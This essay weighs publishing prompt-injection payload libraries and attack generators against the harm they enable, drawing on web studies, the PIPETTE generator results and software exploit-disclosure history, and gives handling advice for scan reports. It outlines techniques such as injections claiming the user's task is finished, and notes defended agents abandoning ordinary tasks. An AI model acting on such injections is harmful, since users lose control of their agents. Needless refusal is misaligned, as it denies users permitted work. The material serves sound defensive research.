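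Google found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could be a handful of pages or thousands. Another finding matters more to the owner of a payload library: the team saw no significant use of the data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025. Google concludes that attackers have not yet used this research at scale.

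*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,387 confirmed injections on 11,722 web pages. The researchers searched for 3,963 phrases in 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 Common Crawl and in some pages from two services that scan internet-connected machines, then checked the matches. In the Common Crawl portion, about eight pages in a million contained an injection.

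Many of the injections were defensive. About 4,100 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 were meant to expose bots. The largest group, nearly 8,900, was meant to make the model produce rubbish or otherwise fail. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or a system prompt. Some injections count in more than one group.

The researchers then gave 100 of the injected pages to 13 models and asked for summaries. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The highest rate was 8%, for small models reading pages as plain text. The models had no tools to misuse, so the test is weak evidence of how an agent that can send email would respond.

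Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections into 363 templates, and 54 of these account for 95% of the total. Much of this repetition comes from individual site owners putting the same text on hundreds of pages, and four of the ten most common templates each appeared on a single website. The repetition is therefore weak evidence that attackers copy from a common source. Two thirds of the pages with archived copies from a year earlier already had an injection then, so 2025 research is an unlikely source for most of them.

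The security company Forcepoint also reported shared templates among ten payloads it described. Proofpoint, another security company, reported in July 2026 that sellers on criminal forums were offering tools from about $150 a month. That price suggests the sellers think they have something buyers couldn't easily put together from free material. It doesn't show that anyone paid, or where the sellers got their payloads.

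Neither of the two web studies traces an attack to a public payload library. They weren't designed to, and a copied payload seldom carries any sign of where it came from. Both also began by searching for known phrases, which makes their finds resemble public payloads by construction and leaves out attacks in unfamiliar wording. An attacker aiming at one company would be more likely to use email or a shared document, which Common Crawl doesn't collect. So the low use of published prompts on the open web is mild evidence that publication has done little harm so far, and it says almost nothing about targeted attacks. (For ordinary software there are better records of what followed the publication of exploits.)

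### Regression tests, detectors and product comparisons

The simplest defensive use of a library is regression testing. A developer runs the same payloads after every change to the model, the filters or the standing instructions to see whether any that used to fail now work. The age of the payloads matters little here, as the difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 shows. The payloads also have to stay the same each time, or they could be the cause of a change in the results.

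A model that passes a test of fixed attacks can still be vulnerable to attacks that adapt. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of Qwen3.6-27B that other researchers had hardened against injection. Five fixed attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time on average, while an automated search that rewrote its injections up to 248 times per task succeeded on 12 of 40 tasks (30%). The search's tasks were easier to attack, so the true gap is probably smaller, but a team that had run only the fixed attacks would have thought the problem nearly solved.

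Libraries also supply examples for training detectors, which then tend to recognise some kinds of attack much better than others. He et al. used PromptGuard, a ready-made detector, to screen input for an agent running the small model Qwen3-4B. It stopped two simple kinds of injection completely, but only cut the success rate of a third, which imitates the agent's own tool definitions, from 42% to 31%. PromptGuard also removed any document it flagged, including the parts the user needed. Across five kinds of attack, the agent finished an average of 26% of its users' tasks with PromptGuard and 44% with no defence.

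Stale data does the most damage when buyers use libraries to compare competing products. HiddenLayer's *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* (2025) complains that vendors train their detectors on the well-known public collections and then score well when a buyer tests them on the same texts. It also criticizes the collections for mixing injections with requests for offensive or politically slanted text that contain no attack technique. Many entries come from hacking contests with one narrow aim, such as making the model say it has been beaten.

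HiddenLayer rated 12 public datasets and advised against using six of them. One of the six, from the HackAPrompt contest, has 602,000 rows, while a dataset that HiddenLayer recommended has 1,000. Another of the six is a repackaged version of the HackAPrompt dataset. As a rough check, the company sent samples from four datasets to three models and counted refusals. The models refused HackAPrompt entries much less often than the better malicious data, apparently because the entries didn't ask for anything a model would need to refuse. The measure is weak, as HiddenLayer admits, because a model also doesn't refuse an attack that succeeds.

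HiddenLayer sells injection defences and testing, and its article ends by recommending companies like itself, so it has reason to rate the free alternatives poorly. The ratings also date from May 2025. But the argument about training on public tests doesn't depend on who makes it, and a buyer can act on it by testing with some payloads that no vendor has seen. HiddenLayer has data of that kind and says it won't publish it, to avoid helping attackers.

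Anyone publishing a payload library faces an awkward trade-off, because the new payloads that would make a fair test of competing products would also help attackers the most. Once those payloads are public, vendors train on them, and they become less useful for both testing and attacks.

### Whether more payloads make a better defence

People who favour publishing often argue that the more attacks defenders can train on, the safer their systems will be. A study by He and colleagues tested something close to this. They ran each of two existing attack generators, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and collected 4,282.

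The researchers then retrained a copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with three methods that neither had been trained on. The most successful method against the copy trained on the larger collection hijacked 47.5% of its tasks, compared with 27.5% for the most successful method against the other copy.

The researchers repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and a second way of retraining. In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks and gets a reward for finishing the user's task without doing the attacker's. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to copy recorded examples of good behaviour. The researchers also built a third generator, PIPETTE-Red, and put its collection through the same tests.

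| Model and retraining method | RL-Hammer's collection | PISmith's collection | PIPETTE-Red's collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, number of injections | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Worst-case hijacking, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Worst-case hijacking, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, number of injections | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Worst-case hijacking, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
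| Worst-case hijacking, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's larger collections gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons with RL-Hammer. This evidence is limited because each percentage comes from only 40 tasks. The largest difference is 19 hijacked tasks against 11, while the other three are differences of one or two tasks and could easily be noise. The tasks were also unusually hard to defend. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) points out that the researchers chose them because simple attacks had already broken them on the unprotected Qwen3-4B.

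The largest collection, PIPETTE-Red's, gave the strongest defence every time, so the results don't show that large collections are harmful either. He and colleagues think variety is what counts. A generator rewarded for success finds one trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, and then rewords it for task after task. PISmith and RL-Hammer both have features meant to prevent this, but these measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers found that it could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

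PIPETTE-Red gives an extra reward for successful injections that use a new strategy. A language model describes how each successful injection works, and a program reduces the descriptions to a short list of basic strategies. An injection counts as new if the strategies already on the list don't explain it.

The same list gives a measure of coverage. The researchers scored, from 0 to 1, how well each generator's collection of strategies explained a set of attacks new to that generator. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 early in its run and PISmith's also stopped improving, while PIPETTE-Red's reached about 0.60. A language model assigns these scores, and nobody has checked them against human judgment. The collections also differ in size and sampling, and the researchers don't claim to have shown that low coverage is the only cause of the weaker defences.

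Some of the defenses with low hijacking rates also made models much less useful. An agent that gives up whenever it sees a suspicious sentence is hard to hijack, but it leaves ordinary tasks unfinished. Supervised fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's injections cut the share of ordinary tasks that Llama-3.1-8B could finish from 40% to 15%.

Defences seem to benefit more from the variety of payloads than from the number, though the evidence for this comes mostly from one study of small models. A library's owner can easily check for variety by counting techniques as well as texts. If 5,000 entries use only six techniques, a few examples of each will probably give other developers most of the benefit, and publishing the rest adds little for anyone.

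### A new payload, an old one and a generator

Of the three, a new payload that has just beaten a well-defended system helps attackers the most relative to defenders. Attackers can use it the day it appears, and if the competition results are typical, it has roughly an even chance or better of working on many other models. The vendor gains the most defensively, because it can reproduce the failure, generate variants and retrain, but it can do all of this from a private report. Publication mainly helps other developers, and only those with the staff to run the payload and some means of responding if it works. Until the vendor has had time to act, publishing the text is likely to do more harm than good.

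The owner of an old payload should first check whether free tools already include it and whether it fails on current models. If both are true, hiding it protects almost nobody, and sharing it gives small developers a regression test they might not otherwise have. Neglected products and small models remain at some risk, but an attacker interested in those has thousands of other payloads to choose from. An old payload that is little known, or that works again on a newer model, deserves the same caution as a new one.

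A generator is the hardest case because it is the most useful to both sides. It can keep producing payloads after defenders have blocked the first ones, and an attacker can give it any goal. The best defence in the PIPETTE study also came from a generator, and no fixed list could have replaced that generator. Defenders have one advantage because they can run a generator against their own system as often as they like, while an attacker has to risk being noticed or practise on a substitute. SIR's results suggest that practising on a substitute partly works.

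The decision to release a payload generator should depend on what it adds to existing tools. Another program that asks an ordinary model to write injections changes little, since several are already free. Trained attacker weights or a list of principles for writing injections that work against current leading models should count as a large supply of new payloads, even if the release contains no finished ones. An owner who doesn't want to withhold such a generator entirely can release the method without the weights or limit who gets the weights.

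## What happened when software exploits and bug reports became public or were stolen

People in software security have argued about publishing flaws for more than two decades, and they have records of what attackers did after publication. The records cover descriptions of flaws, the patches that fix them, and exploit code, which are often published close together. Most known flaws get an identifier in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). A zero-day attack uses a flaw before the flaw is publicly disclosed.

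### Attacks before and after disclosure

Zero-day attacks are hard to count because nobody knows to look for them at the time. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) describe a study they first presented in 2012. They started with disclosed flaws in Windows and Windows software, found the malware that the security company Symantec had linked to each flaw, and took the malicious files' fingerprints from Symantec's antivirus records. They then searched for those files in a history of downloads on 11 million computers. If a file appeared before the flaw's disclosure date, they had found a zero-day attack.

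Bilge and Dumitras found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks went on for between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with an average of 312 days. Fifteen of the 18 flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers studied. After disclosure, they report, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000-fold. Their chart of this increase counts distinct malicious files, of which 183 to 85,000 more appeared each day. Criminals can repackage one exploit as many files, but the researchers doubt that repackaging explains the whole increase.

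The effect is huge, but it concerns flaws for which somebody already had a working exploit. Disclosure seems to have spread exploits from a few attackers to many. The study has no comparison group of similar flaws that stayed secret, and it doesn't measure how many victims of the earlier, quieter attacks were able to protect themselves once they knew.

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, compared attacks on software flaws according to whether each flaw was secret, published without a patch, or patched at the time. They used 14 honeypots, which are computers with no legitimate users, so almost any traffic reaching them is suspicious. They recorded this traffic in nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003, and matched it to 328 randomly chosen flaws. Only 44 of the flaws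 attracted any attacks.

In the paper's simplest comparison, publishing a flaw added 0.74 attacks per computer per day, and patching a published flaw removed 0.48. But the calculation appears to contain a sign error. Attacks on published, unpatched flaws fell from 2.24 a day to 0.28 between the third and fourth periods, and the calculation counts this as a rise of 1.96. Correcting the sign reduces the effect of publishing to about 0.25 attacks a day and the effect of patching to nearly zero.

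The paper's regressions don't depend on that calculation. In one, which compares each flaw with itself over time, publication adds an estimated 0.11 attacks a day, and a patch is associated with a further 0.17. In another, which also allows for the time since publication and patching, published flaws without a patch attract the most attacks, and patching them reduces attacks. Publication increases attacks in all the estimates, but the size of the increase varies, and whether patches are associated with more or fewer attacks depends on the method.

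Patches may increase attacks because they show where the flaw was. Arora and colleagues found that when a flaw's description was published with a patch, the first attack came an average of 16 days later, compared with 40 days without a patch. In open-source software, the fix is often visible before the flaw is published. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 catalogued flaws with patches on GitHub and found that for 97.1% of them, developers had committed the fix before the catalogue entry appeared. The median gap was 18 days. Anyone reading the code changes could work out the flaw before most users had heard of it.

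*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on flaws published to everyone at once, known as full disclosure, with attacks on flaws disclosed through more limited channels. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the possible targets. According to a Temple University course summary of what appears to be the same research, the total volume of attacks didn't change, but more of them came early. That shift would hurt a system owner who patches within a week, but one who takes a year might be no worse off.

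More disclosure doesn't always bring more attacks. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these firms with Chinese technology firms that couldn't get the model. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms, yet the share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from a starting rate of 1.4%. In a second comparison, with large firms outside China, the number of exploited flaws didn't change.

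Mosk thinks the firms were finding flaws that attackers hadn't found yet, and they also fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. This is encouraging for companies that announce their own flaws, but it is much weaker evidence about outsiders who publish before the vendor has a fix, and it doesn't test the effect of publishing exploit code. Anthropic also chose the firms, and the public records don't show whether users installed the patches.

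### The effect of working code

Most flaws never get public exploit code. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) studied 75,807 flaws over six years and found public exploits for 3,164 of them, or about 4%. Half of those exploits came out within two days, but the mean was 91 days because some took far longer. The study covers only when exploit code appears, so it can't show whether the code led to attacks.

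Arora and colleagues included the availability of an exploit in their regressions and found no significant effect. But they counted written instructions as exploits, along with code, and their model left little variation from which to estimate an effect, so their study can't settle whether availability matters.

The largest study of how public exploit code relates to attacks is Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7*, which covers almost 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020. It combines records of repairs at nearly 500 organisations with attack detections from the security company Fortinet and other sources. Public exploit code existed for 6.5% of the flaws, attackers exploited 3.7%, and 1.3% were in both groups. By these figures, attackers exploited about 20% of the flaws with public code and 2.6% of those without.

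Among the exploited flaws, those with public exploit code accounted for nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, and affected six times as many organisations. Computer Weekly reported the fifteenfold figure as a comparison with all flaws that lacked public code, most of which nobody had exploited. Kenna Security notes that some flaws are so easy to exploit that attackers need no code. When it looked only at flaws that let an attacker run programs on the victim's machine, the difference grew to nearly thirtyfold.

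The same features that make a flaw attractive to attackers, such as its presence in popular software, also make researchers want to write an exploit for it. Public exploit code also helps security companies write detection rules, so attacks that use it may be easier to count. Some of the difference would therefore remain even if publication had no effect. I would be surprised if these two factors explained all of a fifteenfold gap, but I can't separate their effect from that of publication with these data.

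The report also compares exploit code published before a patch with code published after one. When the code came first, exploitation happened an average of 98 days earlier. The previous volume put the shift at 47 days, and Kenna Security says the figure grows as the observation period gets longer. The report finds no sign that early publication makes people repair flaws sooner, which is a common defence of it. In the first year, repairs took an average of 63 days when the code came first and 53 when the patch came first. Detection rules also tended to come later when the code came first.

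The report concludes from this that early exploit code harms defenders, and claims to have ruled out every other explanation, but it tested only two, faster repair and faster detection. It didn't test whether code tends to come out early for flaws that are already under attack or slow to fix. The 98 days are best read as a difference between two groups of flaws, and publication may have caused only part of it. The company that commissioned the analysis sells tools for deciding what to patch first, though a separate research firm, the Cyentia Institute, did the work.

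Comparing dates in this way relies on databases that are often wrong. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, examined the dates for 3,758 exploited flaws. In their first measurement, 40% of the exploitation dates were wrong because one of their data collectors had recorded the date an exploit was published instead. Those dates would have made attacks appear to begin as soon as exploit code was published. Another 1,041 dates fell on days when a catalogue listed or imported a backlog, often years after the attacks began.

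In individual cases, the delay between the release of exploit code and the first recorded attacks has ranged from days to months. Dark Reading's *Botnets Send Exploits Within Days to Weeks After Published PoC* reports that honeypots recorded attacks on a Fortinet product within six days of the release of exploit code. The SANS Internet Storm Center (2025) followed a flaw whose public advisory contained exploit code, and saw some probing from July but no attempts to exploit it until November.

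Defenders can also use public exploit code. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) describes a program that turns public exploits into rules for detecting attacks in a company's logs. For 33 of the flaws in its tests, exploit code had been public for a median of 22 days before anyone published a detection rule. Defenders could shorten this gap, during which attackers already have the code, by using the code to write rules.

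### Five thefts and leaks

Publication is a choice, but bug reports and attack tools can also get out against their owner's wishes.

In September 2015 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, announced that an intruder had been reading restricted reports in Bugzilla, its bug tracker. The intruder had the password of a privileged user, who had reused it on another website that was breached. Of the 185 restricted reports the intruder opened, 53 described severe flaws. Mozilla had already fixed 43 of these in the released browser, but the intruder learned of the other ten before they were fixed, in one case almost a year before. Mozilla believed that attackers used one of the flaws to steal files from Firefox users. It afterwards added a second login check for privileged accounts and gave fewer people broad access.

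In August 2016 the Shadow Brokers, a group whose members remain unidentified, began publishing hacking tools that researchers traced to the US National Security Agency. In April 2017 they released EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing. Microsoft had issued a patch a month earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it, and the attacks that followed did enormous damage. In May the WannaCry worm used EternalBlue to spread around the world and disrupted hospitals in Britain, and NotPetya followed in June. The public still doesn't know how the tools got out, so outsiders can't say which of the agency's controls failed.

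In December 2020, the security company FireEye announced the theft of the tools it used for simulated attacks on its clients. It also published more than 300 detection rules for the tools and a list of the flaws that its clients should patch first. None of the tools used an unknown flaw, and FireEye had seen no sign that the thieves had used them. Ordinary password and access rules would not have stopped the thieves, who got in through a tampered update from a supplier, SolarWinds. It's hard to tell how much the detection rules helped, because the tools were already less dangerous than EternalBlue.

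In 2022, an employee of HackerOne, which passes bug reports from researchers to companies, misused their access to the reports. The employee copied some of them and submitted them to customers under another name to collect the rewards, contacting seven customers over about two and a half months and receiving some payments. No alarm drew attention to the unusual access, and HackerOne only started looking after a customer complained of a threatening message. It then traced the employee through its access logs within a day or so.

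Microsoft shares details of flaws with selected security companies before its monthly patches so that they can prepare detection rules. In July 2025, attackers exploited flaws in its SharePoint software at about the time the patches came out, and Microsoft investigated whether a partner had leaked the details. No leak has been publicly confirmed. In August, Microsoft stopped giving exploit code to partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China. Those partners now get a written description instead, when the patch comes out.

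In three of these cases, the people who obtained or may have obtained the material had valid credentials or a legitimate reason to receive it. Strong defenses against outside intruders would have done little to stop them, which matters when deciding who may open a hit log.

### Metasploit and Cobalt Strike

The argument about public attack tools concerns code that works reliably and needs little skill to use. When the developers of React, a popular kit for building websites, disclosed a critical flaw on 3 December 2025, a volunteer wrote an exploit for Metasploit, a public attack tool. Rapid7's *Metasploit Wrap-Up 12/12/2025* (2025) lists the exploit in that week's release, nine days after the disclosure. From then on, anyone could test a server for the flaw, or break into a vulnerable one, with a few commands.

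The best argument for such tools is that defenders often can't tell from a version number whether a system is vulnerable or whether a repair has worked, but they can find out by running the exploit. Supporters of publication also argue, as SC Media does in an article on exploit code and AI, that withholding code does little to stop the most dangerous attackers. State-backed groups can write their own exploits for any flaw worth exploiting. SC Media acknowledges in the same article that unskilled attackers run public code they don't understand, and that this makes exploitation more likely.

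Opponents of publishing exploits argue that an exploit in a free tool lets thousands of people attack a flaw that perhaps a few dozen could have exploited without help, and that most organisations are more likely to be attacked by one of the thousands. Ed Bellis, a founder of Kenna, told Computer Weekly that long-standing practices that many in the field had thought beneficial "are in fact harmful to defenders".

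Both sides can be right about the different attackers they have in mind. Kenna Security's data suggest that unskilled attackers account for a lot of activity, but counting attacks gives a mass scan the same weight as a careful theft of state secrets.

Cobalt Strike is an attack tool that its owner, Fortra, sells only to approved customers. It imitates an intruder who is already inside a network, and security teams use it to practise finding one. Criminals have used cracked copies for years, but in 2023 Fortra and Microsoft obtained a US court order against servers that ran them. Although the sales restriction did not keep the tool from criminals, it gave Fortra legal grounds for acting against misuse, which the publisher of a free tool usually lacks.

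### Why the balance may differ for AI

In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for several months, calling this an experiment in responsible disclosure, a term from software security. Critics also drew on software security, arguing that attackers would build such a model anyway and that defenders needed to study it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that neither side should have assumed the comparison to software security was valid.

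Their framework compares how much publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have got the knowledge anyway or can't apply it. Those who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", where they can use the knowledge but couldn't discover it themselves. Exploit code puts more attackers in that zone by lowering the skill needed. This is a more general form of the opponents' argument against Metasploit. Defenders gain if they didn't already know of the problem, an effective solution exists, and they can get it to everyone who needs it.

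A software patch often takes weeks to write, removes the flaw completely, and reaches many users automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a researcher's 2003 discovery of how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building. They think many kinds of AI misuse are similarly hard to fix because they exploit ordinary social habits. For example, criminals who fake a chief executive's voice on the telephone exploit people's trust in familiar voices, which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

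Prompt injection doesn't fit that argument exactly, because the target is software, which a developer can at least try to change. But one of the framework's questions is whether a weakness is "baked into the fundamentals of the system", and by David C's account, prompt injection is.

Publishing a payload therefore resembles releasing exploit code before a patch, even some time after the vendor has responded. If the software figures apply here, publishing before a patch is worse than publishing after one. They are a rough guide at best, because a model update may stop most uses of a payload without fixing the underlying weakness, and no software study measured such partial repairs.

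The way fixes are delivered helps defenders more than the framework's general argument suggests. When a company runs the model on its own servers, an update reaches every user at once, leaving no unpatched copies like the computers WannaCry infected. The advantage is smaller for models that people download and run themselves. A model update also does not change what an application lets the model do, so each developer still has to limit the model's tools separately.

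Describing a flaw is also closer to supplying a working exploit in prompt injection than in conventional software. A programmer may need days to turn a description of a software flaw into an exploit. A prompt-injection exploit is written in ordinary language, and a language model can write one from a short description, as SIR's attacker model did from its written principles. A researcher who clearly explains a prompt-injection technique but withholds the payload may therefore give attackers more than a software researcher would by doing the same.

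But a description is often all the defender needs too, as in Quarkslab's anonymised account of its client test. Shevlane and Dafoe would count that as a real defensive gain, provided that developers didn't already know of the problem and were able to act on it.

They also reject a common excuse for publishing, that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. If every researcher reasons this way, everything gets published. They suggest asking what decision one would want the whole field to make. The excuse is especially tempting with prompt injection, where finding another payload often takes little effort.

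## Who may see a report, and how to store and share it

A team has to find out where a scan's results are already stored before deciding who may read the report. A scan can copy its payloads into several systems before anyone writes a report, and restricting access to the report doesn't protect those copies.

### Finding every copy

The most obvious copy of a report is on the machine that ran the scan, where garak, for example, saves its full report, summary and hit log. If the scan runs automatically whenever developers change the application, the build system logs everything the scanner prints, and that log is often open to anyone who can read the code. The application under test may also record the conversations. If the application calls a model over the internet, the model's provider receives every payload too.

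People then make more copies when they import results into a ticket system, open them in a hosted viewer, export a spreadsheet or PDF, or paste the most striking example into a chat channel. Backups duplicate most of these copies.

Copies are easier to find if the tester makes up a new random string for the model to repeat in each scan. The tester can later search for that string and find many of the copies, though not those in which the scanner encoded the text. For each copy, the team should write down who can read it, who can delete it and when it expires.

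### What Promptfoo sends to its servers

Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy* explains that in a security scan, the tester's machine always sends the attacks to the target. But if Promptfoo finds neither an OpenAI key nor a ChatGPT login to use, its own servers generate the attacks and grade the replies. Promptfoo's project page advertises that evaluations run entirely on the user's machine and that prompts never leave it, but that doesn't describe a default security scan.

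For generation, those servers receive the application's stated purpose, the settings of the chosen plugins and the tester's email address. If the tester fills in the target setup forms, they also receive the target's address, sample requests and any login headers entered there. For grading, they receive the payload, the target's reply and the criteria for success. For every attempt it grades, Promptfoo therefore receives most of what a hit log contains. A team may accept this, as it does with other suppliers, but it should decide before the scan. Promptfoo now belongs to OpenAI, so a company testing a product built on a competitor's model has an extra reason to read the contract.

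With an OpenAI key, generation and grading go through the tester's own OpenAI account, though the tester can choose another provider for grading. The texts still leave the machine, but they go to a different company. To keep them in-house, the team has to run the model on its own hardware.

| Setting | What it stops | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Own API key | Most generation and grading on Promptfoo's servers | Plugins that run only on those servers, usage statistics, sharing |
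| Remote generation off | Generation on Promptfoo's servers, where a local alternative exists | Usage statistics, licence checks, sharing, test requests to the target, traffic to the chosen model provider |
| Telemetry off | Usage statistics (commands and plugin types, without prompts or replies) | One message recording the opt-out, and all the flows above |
| Sharing off | Upload of results to a sharing service | Local storage of the same results |

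The first row's exception matters most here because the plugins that run only on Promptfoo's servers include the one for indirect prompt injection. The plugins for hijacking and for overriding the system prompt also run only there, as do several multi-turn strategies. A team that wants to test for indirect injection without sending anything out has to write its own tests or buy the on-premises version, which Promptfoo says can run every plugin inside the customer's network.

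The command for planting injections in documents also always uses Promptfoo's servers, even when the tester supplies a key. It sends them the whole document and the attacker's goal, so testers should give it an invented document, never a real contract or personnel file.

In its *Frequently asked questions*, Promptfoo warns that its offline settings are not a network firewall. It advises teams that need strict isolation to block outgoing traffic as well, which also protects them if somebody forgets a setting. It also warns that credentials pasted into a configuration file may end up in the saved results, though keys that the program reads from the machine's environment normally do not.

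### Share links

Sharing a Promptfoo result uploads everything needed to display it. According to Promptfoo's *Sharing*, this can include the prompts, the replies, records of the application's intermediate steps and parts of the target's configuration. Links to the company's cloud service now work only for the person who shared the result and others in the same organisation. Older documentation described links that worked for anyone who had them. A team that shared scans under that arrangement should check whether an old link still opens in a browser that isn't logged in.

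Giving the whole organisation access may still be too broad, since it can include sales staff and contractors. The enterprise version lets an administrator restrict access to a result by team and role.

Teams can also send shared results to their own server. Uploading to it doesn't require a Promptfoo login, so the team has to secure it. The server's address can come from the scan's configuration file, so someone who copies one from the internet, runs it and shares the result may send the whole snapshot to a stranger's server. Promptfoo advises users to accept configuration files only from people they trust.

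### Payloads in tickets

DefectDojo, a program for tracking security findings, turns a garak hit log into findings for developers to work through. According to its manual, each finding's description contains the prompt and the model's output, so anyone with access to the finding can read a payload next to the name of the system it worked on. If the team has connected DefectDojo to another ticket system or to email alerts, the description may be sent there too.

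The import also loses information that developers need to fix the problem. DefectDojo merges all hits with the same probe, target and detector into one finding and records how many there were. Twelve hits might become three findings, and a developer who tests only the payload in each description could miss the other payloads, so the team has to keep the original hit log as well.

According to the manual, DefectDojo identifies a repeated weakness by the probe, its goal and the target's name. It does not use the description, because garak's prompts vary from run to run. A team could therefore get round both problems by replacing the prompt and output with a reference number before importing the log. DefectDojo should still match the findings from one scan to the next, and the developer would use the number to look up the exact text in a more restricted place.

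### A summary and a restricted annex

The same division works for the whole report. The summary describes each weakness in plain words, with its severity, what an attacker could make the application do, who is repairing it and their progress. It leaves out payloads and replies. It should also omit the names of stock probes and the scanner's version, which could be enough for a reader to repeat the attack. The annex holds the payloads, the replies, the failed attempts and the exact scan settings, under the same reference numbers as the summary.

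Splitting a report this way agrees with the main official guidance on security testing, NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2008). NIST, the US standards agency, advises testers to prepare a report in several formats if it has several audiences. For tests that try to trick employees, it asks for a detailed report of both failed and successful tactics. Prompt injection is similar enough for the same advice to apply, and the failed tactics belong in the annex.

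If the model revealed a live password or access key during the scan, the owner of that credential should change it the same day, and the tester should replace it in the annex with a marker such as [REMOVED KEY]. The engineer needs to know that the model leaked a key but almost never needs the key itself. The tester should also remove customers' personal data from the annex for the same reason.

| Reader | Summary | Annex |
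|---|---|---|
| Testers | Yes | All of it |
| Engineers repairing the application | Yes | All entries for their application, including failed attempts |
| Head of security | Yes | On request |
| Executives and board | Yes | No |
| Teams with similar applications | Yes | A description of the technique, and a payload if they need to test for it |
| Outside auditors | Yes | A supervised look at a sample |

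### Choosing a label

The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is a set of labels that senders of sensitive information use to limit how far recipients may share it. FIRST (2022), an international association of incident-response teams, maintains the current version, which has four labels, one with an additional stricter form.

| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the people in the meeting or exchange where the source disclosed it |
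| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need it |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

Marking the annex RED would hinder repairs, because an engineer who received a RED payload could not show it to the colleague who maintains the filter. Enel CERT's *Traffic Light Protocol*, the rules of an energy company's security team, reserves RED for information that nobody can act on effectively without significant risk to the organisations involved. It recommends AMBER+STRICT for information that requires support from others to act on, which fits a hit log well.

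AMBER+STRICT alone is too loose for the annex. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, says the label restricts information to the recipient's organisation, but a large company may have thousands of employees who could claim an interest, so the annex also needs a list of named readers. The summary can carry AMBER+STRICT without the list, or plain AMBER if the company has to inform clients. GREEN would be a mistake for either part while the weakness remains, because the White House's *Federal Government Use of TLP* (2024) allows recipients to share GREEN material with peers and partner organisations.

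A label is a request that people have to follow. It doesn't encrypt a file or stop anyone from forwarding it.

### Storage, access logs and deletion

In a 2008 guide, NIST recommends keeping test data on removable media or on a system separated from the everyday network, and giving access only to people whose work requires it. It also recommends encrypting the data and using a different login for the encrypted files than for the machine, so a thief who guesses the laptop's password still can't open the annex. For sending results, NIST suggests encrypting each file, using an encrypted connection, or delivering a copy by hand. The encryption standard in the guide has a newer version, but the rest of the advice still holds.

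NIST asks testers to log their actions, including the time, target, tool and command. A team should also log who opens the annex. HackerOne had such a log but checked it only after a customer complained, so the team should set up alerts for when somebody downloads many entries at once or opens the annex from an unfamiliar account.

How long to keep the material depends on its use. NIST sets no period and tells organisations without a rule of their own to choose one in the test plan. It does give a good reason to keep some records: a company can use them to see whether it is repairing weaknesses faster and which kinds keep coming back. The summary is enough for that, so the company can keep it for years. The team can delete the annex soon after a successful retest, except for payloads it wants to run again after future changes. It can move those to the payload library without the replies or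 the name of the system they worked against.

A deleted file can normally be recovered for a while. NIST describes stronger measures, from overwriting the data to shredding the disk, and refers readers to a separate guide, SP 800-88, now in its second revision (Securis, *Beyond the Wipe*, 2025). A team can't overwrite or shred a cloud company's disks, but if it stored the annex only in encrypted form, it can make the remaining copies useless by destroying every copy of the key. Outside testers need a deletion date too. According to NIST, some organisations bar them from all test data once they have delivered the final report. NIST says someone from the tested organisation should then check that the data has gone.

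### When too few people can see the payloads

An engineer who receives only "indirect prompt injection, severity high" can't reproduce the failure, so they can't tell whether the weakness lies in a filter, the system prompt or a tool with too many permissions. They may block a few suspicious phrases and close the ticket. Nobody will know whether that worked because, in NIST's view, testers can verify a repair only by running a mirror copy of the original test.

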